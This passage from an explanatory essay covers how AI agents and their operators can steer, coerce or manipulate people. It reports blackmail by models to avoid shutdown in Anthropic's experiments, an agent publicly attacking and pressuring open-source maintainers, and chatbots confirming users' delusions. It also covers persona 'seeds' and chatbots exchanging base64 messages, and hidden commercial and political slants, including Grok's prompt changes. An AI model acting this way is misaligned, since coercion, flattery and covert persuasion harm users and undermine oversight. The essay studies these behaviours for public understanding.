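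Krook measures the gap by asking, in five scenarios, whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would each be liable. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for the user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and the other nine are no.

That count overstates the gap. Five of the nine are the AI system itself, which has no money to pay a fine and can't go to prison. A victim also needs only one responsible person, so it doesn't matter that a developer escapes liability if the user is convicted. The serious cases are those where the agent exceeds its instructions or nobody can identify the user. Krook points out that when the user can't be identified, the worker may be the only human the police can find, which gives them a strong incentive to hold her responsible.

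The gap should also narrow as people learn what agents do, because a negligence claim depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. In 2023 a user could plausibly say he had no idea an agent might hire strangers, but that excuse becomes weaker with every reported case.

The problem won't disappear, because operators can exploit it. Someone who wants a crime committed has good reason to give his AI agent a broad goal and avoid checking how it pursues that goal, just as he might with a human subordinate. A prosecutor would have to show that he foresaw the result, but his written instructions would look innocent.

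Krook proposes strict liability, which holds people responsible for a harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless. He would apply it to users and workers for risks that are common knowledge, and to developers for harm large enough to threaten the public. He compares agents to dangerous animals, whose keepers are liable for the damage if the animals escape.

The argument works well for users and developers, who choose what to release and can insure against the consequences. It works poorly for workers, because the agent has kept them from seeing what they are doing, and a law that punished them would fall on the people who had least control. Krook's milder proposal, that workers should have to ask questions when a task looks suspicious, seems fairer, but it would do little against a plan made of errands that don't look suspicious.

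### Blackmail in the laboratory

Hiring works only if somebody is willing to do the job. An AI agent may need the cooperation of one particular person, such as the manager who can switch it off, and that person may refuse the money.

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the main experiment, a model managed email for a fictional firm. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information. Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

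| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), adapted scenario | 12% |
| o3 (OpenAI), adapted scenario | 9% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI), adapted scenario | 1% |

Anthropic changed the scenario for the last three models, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

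Critics replied that the scenario was contrived. The inbox contained little besides the shutdown and the affair, which seemed designed to make the model connect them, and the designers had ruled out less harmful ways of avoiding the shutdown. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply have continued the story. Anthropic conceded that it had deliberately left the models few options, and said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

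The objection is right that a 96% rate in a trap is almost no guide to how often an office assistant will threaten its manager. But the result shows that safety training had not ruled out coercion in these models, which date from the first half of 2025.

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting, because a model playing along with the testers would be expected to blackmail more often when it concluded that it was being tested. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

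### Pressure on two maintainers

The first well-known case outside a laboratory came in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. After he rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him. Krook quotes Shambaugh describing it as "attempting to damage my reputation and shame me into accepting" the code.

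The article did not persuade Shambaugh to accept the code. An anonymous person later claimed to have set up the agent as an experiment, and denied telling it to write the article. If that is true, a system with a very modest goal tried to coerce someone without being told to. If it isn't, an operator used the agent to bully a volunteer and then blamed the software. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, so this is a small example of Krook's responsibility gap.

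In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure another maintainer, who also refused. Unlike a public attack, fake identities deceive the target about how many people agree with the request, which makes giving way look reasonable.

People have used this method successfully. In 2022 a tired volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a widely used program for compressing files. Several accounts, which investigators now think were fake, complained that he was too slow and should share control. He shared it with a helpful contributor, who later hid a back door in the program. A Microsoft engineer discovered the back door in 2024, largely by luck.

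Both maintainers who faced an agent could see what it was trying to make them do and were free to refuse. A worker given one harmless-looking piece of a plan lacks that advantage. Threats and public attacks are also risky for an agent that needs to stay hidden, because they draw attention. But two refusals are a small sample, and we are less likely to hear about maintainers who quietly gave in. The XZ campaign took patience and a lot of someone's time. An agent could run the same campaign against hundreds of maintainers at once, and would need only one who was tired enough to give in.

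## Dependence, attachment and direct access to the brain

An agent that persuades, pays or threatens Dana has to do so again for each errand, and she can refuse each time. If she already habitually asked it which errands to take, it would hardly need to persuade her. People can reach that point gradually, by letting a system judge for them, by growing attached to it, or by coming to share false beliefs that it keeps confirming. An electrode in the brain could in principle produce some of the same changes without any conversation.

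### Letting a chatbot decide

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes one form of this habit. In "belief offloading", people rely on an AI system to form and maintain their beliefs, and this reliance then affects how they act and what else they believe.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often its chatbot, Claude, takes over people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had one version of Claude discard irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rate the rest.

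They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to have these effects, from none to severe. For example, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe.

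| What the chat could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate or severe chats | Severe, as share of all chats | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 7,200 | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | User trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 7,883 | Over 0.01% | None found |
| Actions | User hands over decisions across her life | 13,172 | Over 0.01% | 0.018% |

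Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

In the relationship chats, some users asked Claude to write every word of their romantic messages. Claude supplied the text and emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before replying, and they came back for the next step. In about 50 cases, users regretted sending messages that Claude had written or coached, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

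About one in ten of the chats that could seriously distort someone's beliefs contained signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false idea. About one in fifty of the chats that could seriously distort someone's actions contained such signs, usually regret. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

Most of these people were not instruments in the strict sense, because they had asked for the chatbot's help and what they did with it, such as sending a clumsy break-up message, served nobody else's goal. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone can be harmless, as when a child defers to a parent. But these people rarely argued with the chatbot, and a person who sends whatever it writes would also send a message that served somebody else's goal.

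In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings stayed above average even when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but fell well below it when they had acted or made a judgement against their own values. Users could evidently tell when they had sent the wrong message, but not when they had come to believe something false. Training on such ratings would therefore reward harm that users don't notice, just as it rewards flattery.

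The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose during 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study has two weaknesses. It used Claude to rate Claude's own conversations, and although more than 95% of the ratings came within one level of a human's, moderate and severe are only one level apart. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone was becoming more dependent over time.

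### What people can no longer do alone

Better evidence of change over months comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The system marks suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor works. The study included only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

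Before the doctors started using the system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced and had used the system for only a few months.

The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A randomised trial gives some support to the idea that the help itself does harm, though it studied pupils learning a new skill, whereas the doctors seem to have been losing one they already had. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports that Turkish secondary-school pupils who were given a chatbot for mathematics practice raised their practice scores by 48%, but did 17% worse in a later exam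 without it than pupils who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed this loss.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars but have satellite navigation. The loss matters more when people need the skill to check the system. A doctor who has stopped noticing adenomas cannot tell when the software has missed one. Similarly, someone who has stopped weighing arguments cannot inspect and reject a chatbot's reasons, and persuasion is rational only if they can.

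### The campaign for GPT-4o

Attachment is different because people may understand what a system does and still not want to lose it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o altogether. Many users protested, and some described the removal as the death of a friend or lover. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

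OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It said it had earlier brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed time to move creative work to newer models, and partly because they preferred its warmth. So the campaign to keep GPT-4o included people with an ordinary complaint about a product as well as people grieving its loss.

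Strong attachment seems to affect a small share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, such as putting it before real relationships or obligations. That would be 1.2 million of 800 million people, according to Platformer. Sharma and colleagues found that the most attached Claude users generally treated the chatbot as a therapist or a romantic partner.

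The users' campaign still changed OpenAI's decision about whether to keep GPT-4o running. In Anthropic's experiment, models tried to avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, whereas GPT-4o was kept running because people were fond of it. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned this. But a misaligned system trying to avoid being switched off would be safer with a million devoted users than with one executive it had blackmailed.

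### People who spread chatbot personas

Some attached users went on to work for the chatbot, or at least believed they did. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. These users posted on behalf of what Lopez calls Spiral Personas, chatbot characters that claimed to be self-aware and wrote obsessively about spirals and "recursion".

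In the typical case, a user later said that his ChatGPT had "awakened" in April 2025. In May he introduced the character on Reddit, along with a long manifesto it had written. By June the two had a joint project, such as a website, a discussion group or a campaign for AI rights. Many users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Other users made "spores", files that describe a particular character in enough detail to restore it later or move it to another company's model.

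By July some users were posting only the chatbot's words. In one exchange, two chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that is easy for computers to read but hard for people, while their users presumably kept copying the messages back and forth. If those users no longer knew what they were passing on, they were close to being unwitting helpers. Lopez decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence, among other things.

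Lopez traced nearly all the cases to GPT-4o and noticed a clear decline after OpenAI first removed it. The people affected seemed unusually likely to use psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, to have a mental illness or brain injury, or to be interested in mysticism. But Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group, so these are impressions, and nobody knows how many people were involved.

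Lopez thinks the pattern most likely emerged without a plan, as it does with biological parasites, but takes seriously the possibility that an AI system was recruiting people for its own purposes. A character whose words lead people to copy it will become more common, whether or not anything intends it. Chain letters spread in the same way. Their readers copy them and send them on, but a chain letter has no goal for them to serve, so they are not instruments in the sense used here.

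Imitation could explain much of the content. Chatbots learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines becoming conscious, and they tend to match the user's tone. Lopez found a few characters that opposed the spiral cult, which seemed to mirror their users. Jan Kulveit, commenting under Lopez's post, traced parts of the pattern to earlier episodes, including Microsoft's Sydney chatbot and the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA. He expected these parts to recombine in another form even if developers removed every mention of spirals from their training data.

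Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the account left out what the people believed. He argued that someone who thought a trapped, conscious being needed their help might well post strange texts on Reddit out of misguided altruism, not because they were infected. He compared the post to a description of Christians that treats the New Testament as a text replicating through its hosts, without mentioning that they think it is true. Lopez replied that many of these users were also driven by an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged, and that a parasite can still harm a willing host.

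Both could be right about different people. Someone who reads about machine consciousness, finds the case convincing and campaigns for AI rights is pursuing her own ends, even if she is mistaken. If a chatbot has told another user every night for a month that she alone can see the truth, she may sincerely share those ends, but the flattery has bypassed her judgement. Their posts would look identical, so public accounts can't show how many users belong in each group. Finding out would require reading their private conversations from the beginning.

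*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction is that the seeds that spread best should take over even if users enjoy them less. If users are instead mainly pursuing their own interests, activity should follow the models they like talking to. The decline in activity after GPT-4o disappeared fits the second prediction better, although Lopez found that other models could keep an existing character going.

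### When a chatbot keeps agreeing

For some people, the beliefs themselves become dangerous. In the Claude study, some users initially suspected that someone was watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" as the supposed conspiracy grew. Most of those who acted on such beliefs, for example by leaving a partner or confronting the alleged conspirators, still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

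Psychiatrists at King's College London and their colleagues have proposed an explanation that treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, meaning information that seems to come from a social partner (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026, *Playing with the dials of belief*). In their account, how far a reply changes someone's mind depends on how reliable it seems compared with what that person already believes.

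A chatbot's repeated agreement can greatly strengthen a person's suspicion if he treats it as evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his colleagues are following him. He asks a chatbot about seven separate incidents, and each time it agrees that the incident looks suspicious. If he assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when his theory is true as when it is false, each answer doubles the odds, and seven answers raise his estimate from 1% to about 56%. If he assumes agreement is only 1.1 times as likely when the theory is true, his estimate rises to about 2%. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its answers are not evidence, and his estimate should stay at 1%.

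Morrin and colleagues suggest that many ordinary product settings, which they call "interaction dials", affect how reliable a chatbot seems. A long memory lets the chatbot bring back earlier themes, which gives a user's private theory a history. A warm, agreeable manner makes its statements more persuasive. Fast replies keep people in the conversation and leave them less time to check anything with a friend. The researchers present these effects as hypotheses and say that nobody yet knows which settings matter most.

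Experiments support parts of the account. Morrin and colleagues cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while the participants tended to see the chatbot as unbiased. Morrin and colleagues also cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. So a long conversation with a chatbot doesn't inevitably make false beliefs worse, and the effect depends largely on whether the chatbot challenges them.

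None of this shows that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Many patients in the reported cases had a history of proneness to psychosis, unstable moods, isolation or sleeplessness, and some were taking stimulants or drugs for Parkinson's disease that act on dopamine. People who are already becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more because the world has started to frighten them. Morrin and colleagues therefore think that in most cases the chatbot triggers, prolongs or shapes an illness but is not its only cause.

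Their earlier review could not settle the matter because it relied on journalism. Newspapers report the most dramatic cases and seldom have the patient's medical history. A first version of the review covered 17 reported cases, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, and DIGIT puts the number of media reports in the study at 20.

The largest figures come from OpenAI, which estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

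These figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused the users' distress. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. The first figure, 0.07%, is also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged five users in every 10,000, those mistakes would account for most of it. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably.

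OpenAI's changes to the model show that its replies depend partly on how it is designed. In difficult conversations about mental health, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But across the tests the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and better replies don't prove that fewer people became ill.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs to model how a user and a chatbot influence each other's false beliefs, and how that influence builds up and fades. The logs came from people who had shown delusional thinking, so we can't learn from them how many similar people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

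A natural experiment could come closer to an answer. Morrin and colleagues propose checking whether signs of unusual beliefs change after each major change to a chatbot. For example, ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats in April 2025. If psychiatric admissions involving heavy chatbot use rose soon after such a change, and faster where more people had received it, prior illness alone would be a poor explanation. Researchers would need usage data that only the companies hold.

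### What an electrode can make someone do

People have imagined a more direct method since at least 1963, when José Delgado, a Yale physiologist, faced a fighting bull in a ring near Córdoba, Spain. He had implanted electrodes in its brain, and when it charged, he pressed a button on a radio transmitter and the bull stopped.

Delgado said that he had inhibited the bull's aggression. Critics, including the psychologist Elliot Valenstein, pointed out that the bull also turned to one side, and that Delgado had stimulated a region involved in movement. On that reading, the stimulation made it hard for the bull to keep charging and may not have changed its mood.

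In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar and colleagues (2002) achieved finer control by a different method. One electrode made a rat feel a touch on its left whiskers and another a touch on its right. When the rat turned towards the touch, a third electrode stimulated a reward pathway in its brain. An operator with a laptop up to 500 metres away could then guide rats up ladders and across brightly lit open ground, which they normally avoid.

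The operator directed the rat with signals it had learned to interpret and a reward it could not refuse. The rat still moved its own legs and chose where to step.

Stimulation has also affected people's sense of why they act. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado described a patient who turned his head and body whenever his brain was stimulated. Asked what he was doing, the patient said that he was looking for his slippers, or that he had heard a noise, unaware that the stimulation had caused the movement. In *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans* (2009), Desmurget and colleagues produced an urge to move in patients having brain surgery. With a stronger current, the patients believed that they had moved when they had not.

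So an electrode can produce a false belief, but only a very simple one, about the person's own body at that moment.

More evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send regular pulses to one region, usually to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Some patients have become impulsive or manic. Bejjani and colleagues (1999) described a woman with no history of depression. Within seconds of doctors switching on one misplaced electrode contact, she began to weep and said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered less than two minutes after they switched it off.

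*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione et al., 2014) describes a Dutch man whose implant treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder. He developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whom he had hardly listened to before, and lost it whenever the implant's batteries ran down. The stimulation appears to have caused the new preference, but his doctors hadn't chosen Johnny Cash and had no way to make him prefer another singer instead.

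In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath, working in New Orleans, described an attempt to make a gay man heterosexual. They stimulated a brain region that gave him intense pleasure while exposing him to heterosexual films and then to a woman they had paid. They claimed success, but they had only one patient and no comparison, and he was under strong pressure to say what the doctors wanted. The case is therefore a better example of what an operator might attempt than of what stimulation can do.

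### Implants in 2025 and 2026

Today's implants are much better at reading the brain than at writing to it. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) describes a system tested with four people who had severe paralysis. It could decode sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It sometimes picked up numbers that participants were silently counting, so the researchers added a password that participants had to imagine saying before the system would decode their inner speech.

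This threatens privacy, but it is far from reading someone's opinions. The electrodes were in the motor cortex, where the brain prepares the movements of speech, and the participants had cooperated in training the system. It decoded words they were forming in their heads, so it would have no way to detect a belief that someone wasn't putting into words at that moment.

Writing signals to the brain is cruder than reading them. Valle and colleagues (2025) stimulated the touch area of the brain in people with spinal injuries, who felt edges and movement on a hand that had lost sensation. In February 2025 American regulators approved a deep brain stimulator from Medtronic that monitors a signal linked to Parkinson's symptoms and changes its output automatically, within limits that a doctor sets. Software therefore already adjusts, from moment to moment, how strongly some people's brains are stimulated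 to control tremor and stiffness.

Sensations and movements are comparatively easy to target because the brain maps them in similar ways from person to person. Nobody has found such a map for beliefs. The belief that an election was stolen depends on memories, language, trust in particular people and many other beliefs, and the cells involved are spread across the brain in a pattern that differs between individuals. An electrode excites a mix of cells around its tip. To install a chosen belief, an operator would have to know which pattern of activity corresponded to it in a particular person, produce that pattern and prevent her from revising the belief in light of her others. No published experiment has done any of these things.

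An operator might instead copy the method used on the rats and reward a person's brain whenever she expressed the desired opinion. This would not require a map of beliefs, but it would require surgery, and few people have suitable implants. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its device was designed to read brain signals, mainly so that paralysed people can control a computer.

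A more immediate danger is that patients come to depend on their brain stimulators. Someone whose tremor or depression returns soon after her stimulator stops has a strong reason to obey whoever can switch it off. This would be ordinary coercion, which doesn't require changing her beliefs.

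## How whoever runs an AI system can steer its users

An operator can steer people who already bring their questions to its chatbot, without putting an electrode in anyone's brain. Suppose Dana asks the chatbot which savings account to open. The reply sounds helpful, but the operator could have favoured a particular bank at five points before she read it.

A chatbot's operator could steer users towards a particular bank in several ways. The operator chooses the training data, from which the model learns what people say about banks. During training, it could reward replies that recommend the bank. It could also name the bank in the system prompt, or sell the bank a place in the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot searches the web before answering, the operator could leave out sites that criticise the bank.

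| Point of control | Who can normally see it | How an outsider could detect a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Compare answers with those of models trained on other material |
| Behaviour rewarded in training | The developer and the people who rate replies | Test the model on many topics, as many kinds of user |
| System prompt | The company that deploys the chatbot | Read a published or leaked copy, or look for sudden changes in answers |
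| Sources retrieved | The company that runs the search, though users may see citations | Repeat the search independently and look for what is missing |
| Paid placement | The operator and the advertiser | Check labels and contracts, or compare how the chatbot describes rival products |

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but anyone who obtains a copy can read the instructions. Training a slant into the model takes longer, but the slant is harder to expose because it is spread across the numbers that make up the model. A whistleblower would have to leak the training records rather than the prompt.

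Training can also slant a model without anyone intending it. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' history summaries shifted readers' opinions even when the facts were accurate and the questions neutral. So checking the facts isn't enough to rule out a slant, and an operator caught favouring one side could plausibly blame the training data.

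An AI system can also influence users through autocomplete suggestions, as well as answers. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Those who got slanted suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, this can happen even when people ignore the suggestions.

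### Advertisements inside the advice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked advertisements into its replies. A language model inferred each user's age, interests and personality from their messages and identified the topic. The system then picked one of ten products for that topic at random and prompted the chatbot to mention it.

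The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality as they used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw replies with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which made six groups of about 30 people.

When a chatbot showed people advertisements, 67% to 88% of them, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised these as advertising. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements.

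About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. About 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

The groups were too small to settle how advertising affects trust, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone bought anything. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice closer to a real purchase by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

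Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
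| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference to how often people chose sponsored books unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. Compared with the search engine, the persuading chatbot won over the equivalent of half the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. Even the chatbot that hid its purpose won over nearly a quarter of them.

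People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them in a few flat words. These tactics predicted people's choices better than the chatbots' praise for sponsored books did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. If the tactics did influence people, that helps to explain why labels did so little. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label knows to be wary of that book, but not that the chatbot has undersold the others.

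The headline result, nearly three times as many sponsored choices, comes from comparing a sales pitch with a place at the top of a list. The study didn't test a human bookseller. The books cost at most $10, participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. People would probably check more before choosing a mortgage.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion genuinely convinced people, because those in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But more than 60% in every group took the dollar, even though the average book cost $7.40, so few seem to have cared much about their choice. When people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and hardly at all in the search group.

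### Political slants, open and hidden

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a hidden political slant. The researchers secretly added text to every message that 299 American Democrats and Republicans sent to GPT-3.5. The added text made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

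People moved towards the chatbot's political slant even when it went against their own party. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Noticing the slant didn't reduce its effect, although people who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

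These shifts are for an invented city and were measured straight after the chat. In a second task, the chatbots also changed opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most participants began by asking what the subject was. An operator may have the most influence over people who have no opinion yet and are asking for an explanation.

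He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested slants that people could see. They ran two experiments with 705 Americans, using fact-checking chatbots built on GPT-5.1. A system prompt gave each chatbot a left- or right-leaning outlook, and a filter limited its searches to news outlets on that side. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false. They then checked four with each chatbot and rated them again.

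Both chatbots generally raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, whatever the participant's politics. The one exception was that trust in a true headline rose less when the headline favoured the other side and the participant also saw the chatbot as belonging to that side.

This is reassuring about assistants whose politics are visible, at least when they get the facts right. But people also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't reach a verdict, which suggests that an operator who controls a chatbot's verdicts can influence even people who distrust the chatbot's politics. He and colleagues marked each source as left- or right-leaning, so the experiment can't show what a concealed slant would do.

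Warning people in advance may help more than leaving them to notice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT after giving a view that most economists reject. Telling some of them beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive. Fisher's team only compared people who happened to notice a slant with people who didn't, which is weaker evidence about whether awareness protects anyone.

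But a warning can also stop people from learning something true. In this experiment ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold. An operator with a rival product could use the same kind of warning to discredit an honest assistant.

### Predicting how far someone will move

An auditor looking for a hidden motive would want to tell from a conversation how much it changed the user, but existing methods do this badly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal that could harm the user, such as promoting risky investments. In others its hidden goal was meant to benefit the user, or it had none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

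The researchers then applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores. Eight had no detectable relationship with how far people's ratings moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. As in the Google DeepMind experiments, manipulative language was a poor predictor of how far people changed their minds.

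Asking language models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The best model was still off by about 14 points on average. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so assuming that nobody would change their mind would have been only slightly less accurate. Such predictions are nearly useless for a single conversation, though they might help an auditor compare thousands. An operator could use the same tool to choose the reply most likely to change someone's mind. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the changes in ratings lasted.

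### Grok's instructions

The clearest public cases of an operator's instructions changing a chatbot's answers involve Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and also replies to posts on his social network, X. Grok had four such incidents in 2025.

| Incident | What xAI admitted | What remained inference |
|---|---|---|
| February: Grok left out some sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump | An unauthorised change to its prompt | Whether anyone senior wanted the change |
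| May: Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | An unauthorised change that directed a specific answer on a political topic | Who made it, why, and the exact wording |
| July: Grok praised Hitler | An update that brought back old instructions for 16 hours | How far training and newer instructions contributed |
| July: Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before giving its own | The model was trying to align itself with the company | Why it had learned to do so |

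Grok produced text it presented as the May instruction, but chatbots often invent such details. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which led some people to suspect him, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. IT-Online reported that xAI promised tighter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

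Publication didn't prevent the July incident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these had led Grok to repeat extremist views from surrounding posts.

Observers pointed to a different instruction. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) noted that xAI had updated Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell the model to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Both explanations could be partly right. xAI said it had identified the cause by experimenting with the instructions, which outsiders could not do on the live system. It also said that a change to other code had introduced the old lines, so a published prompt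 may not contain everything the model receives.

The other July incident did not require such a line. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said because it knew xAI had built it. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Nothing shows that anyone had told the model to defer to its owner, and someone who checked its prompt for such an order might have found none.

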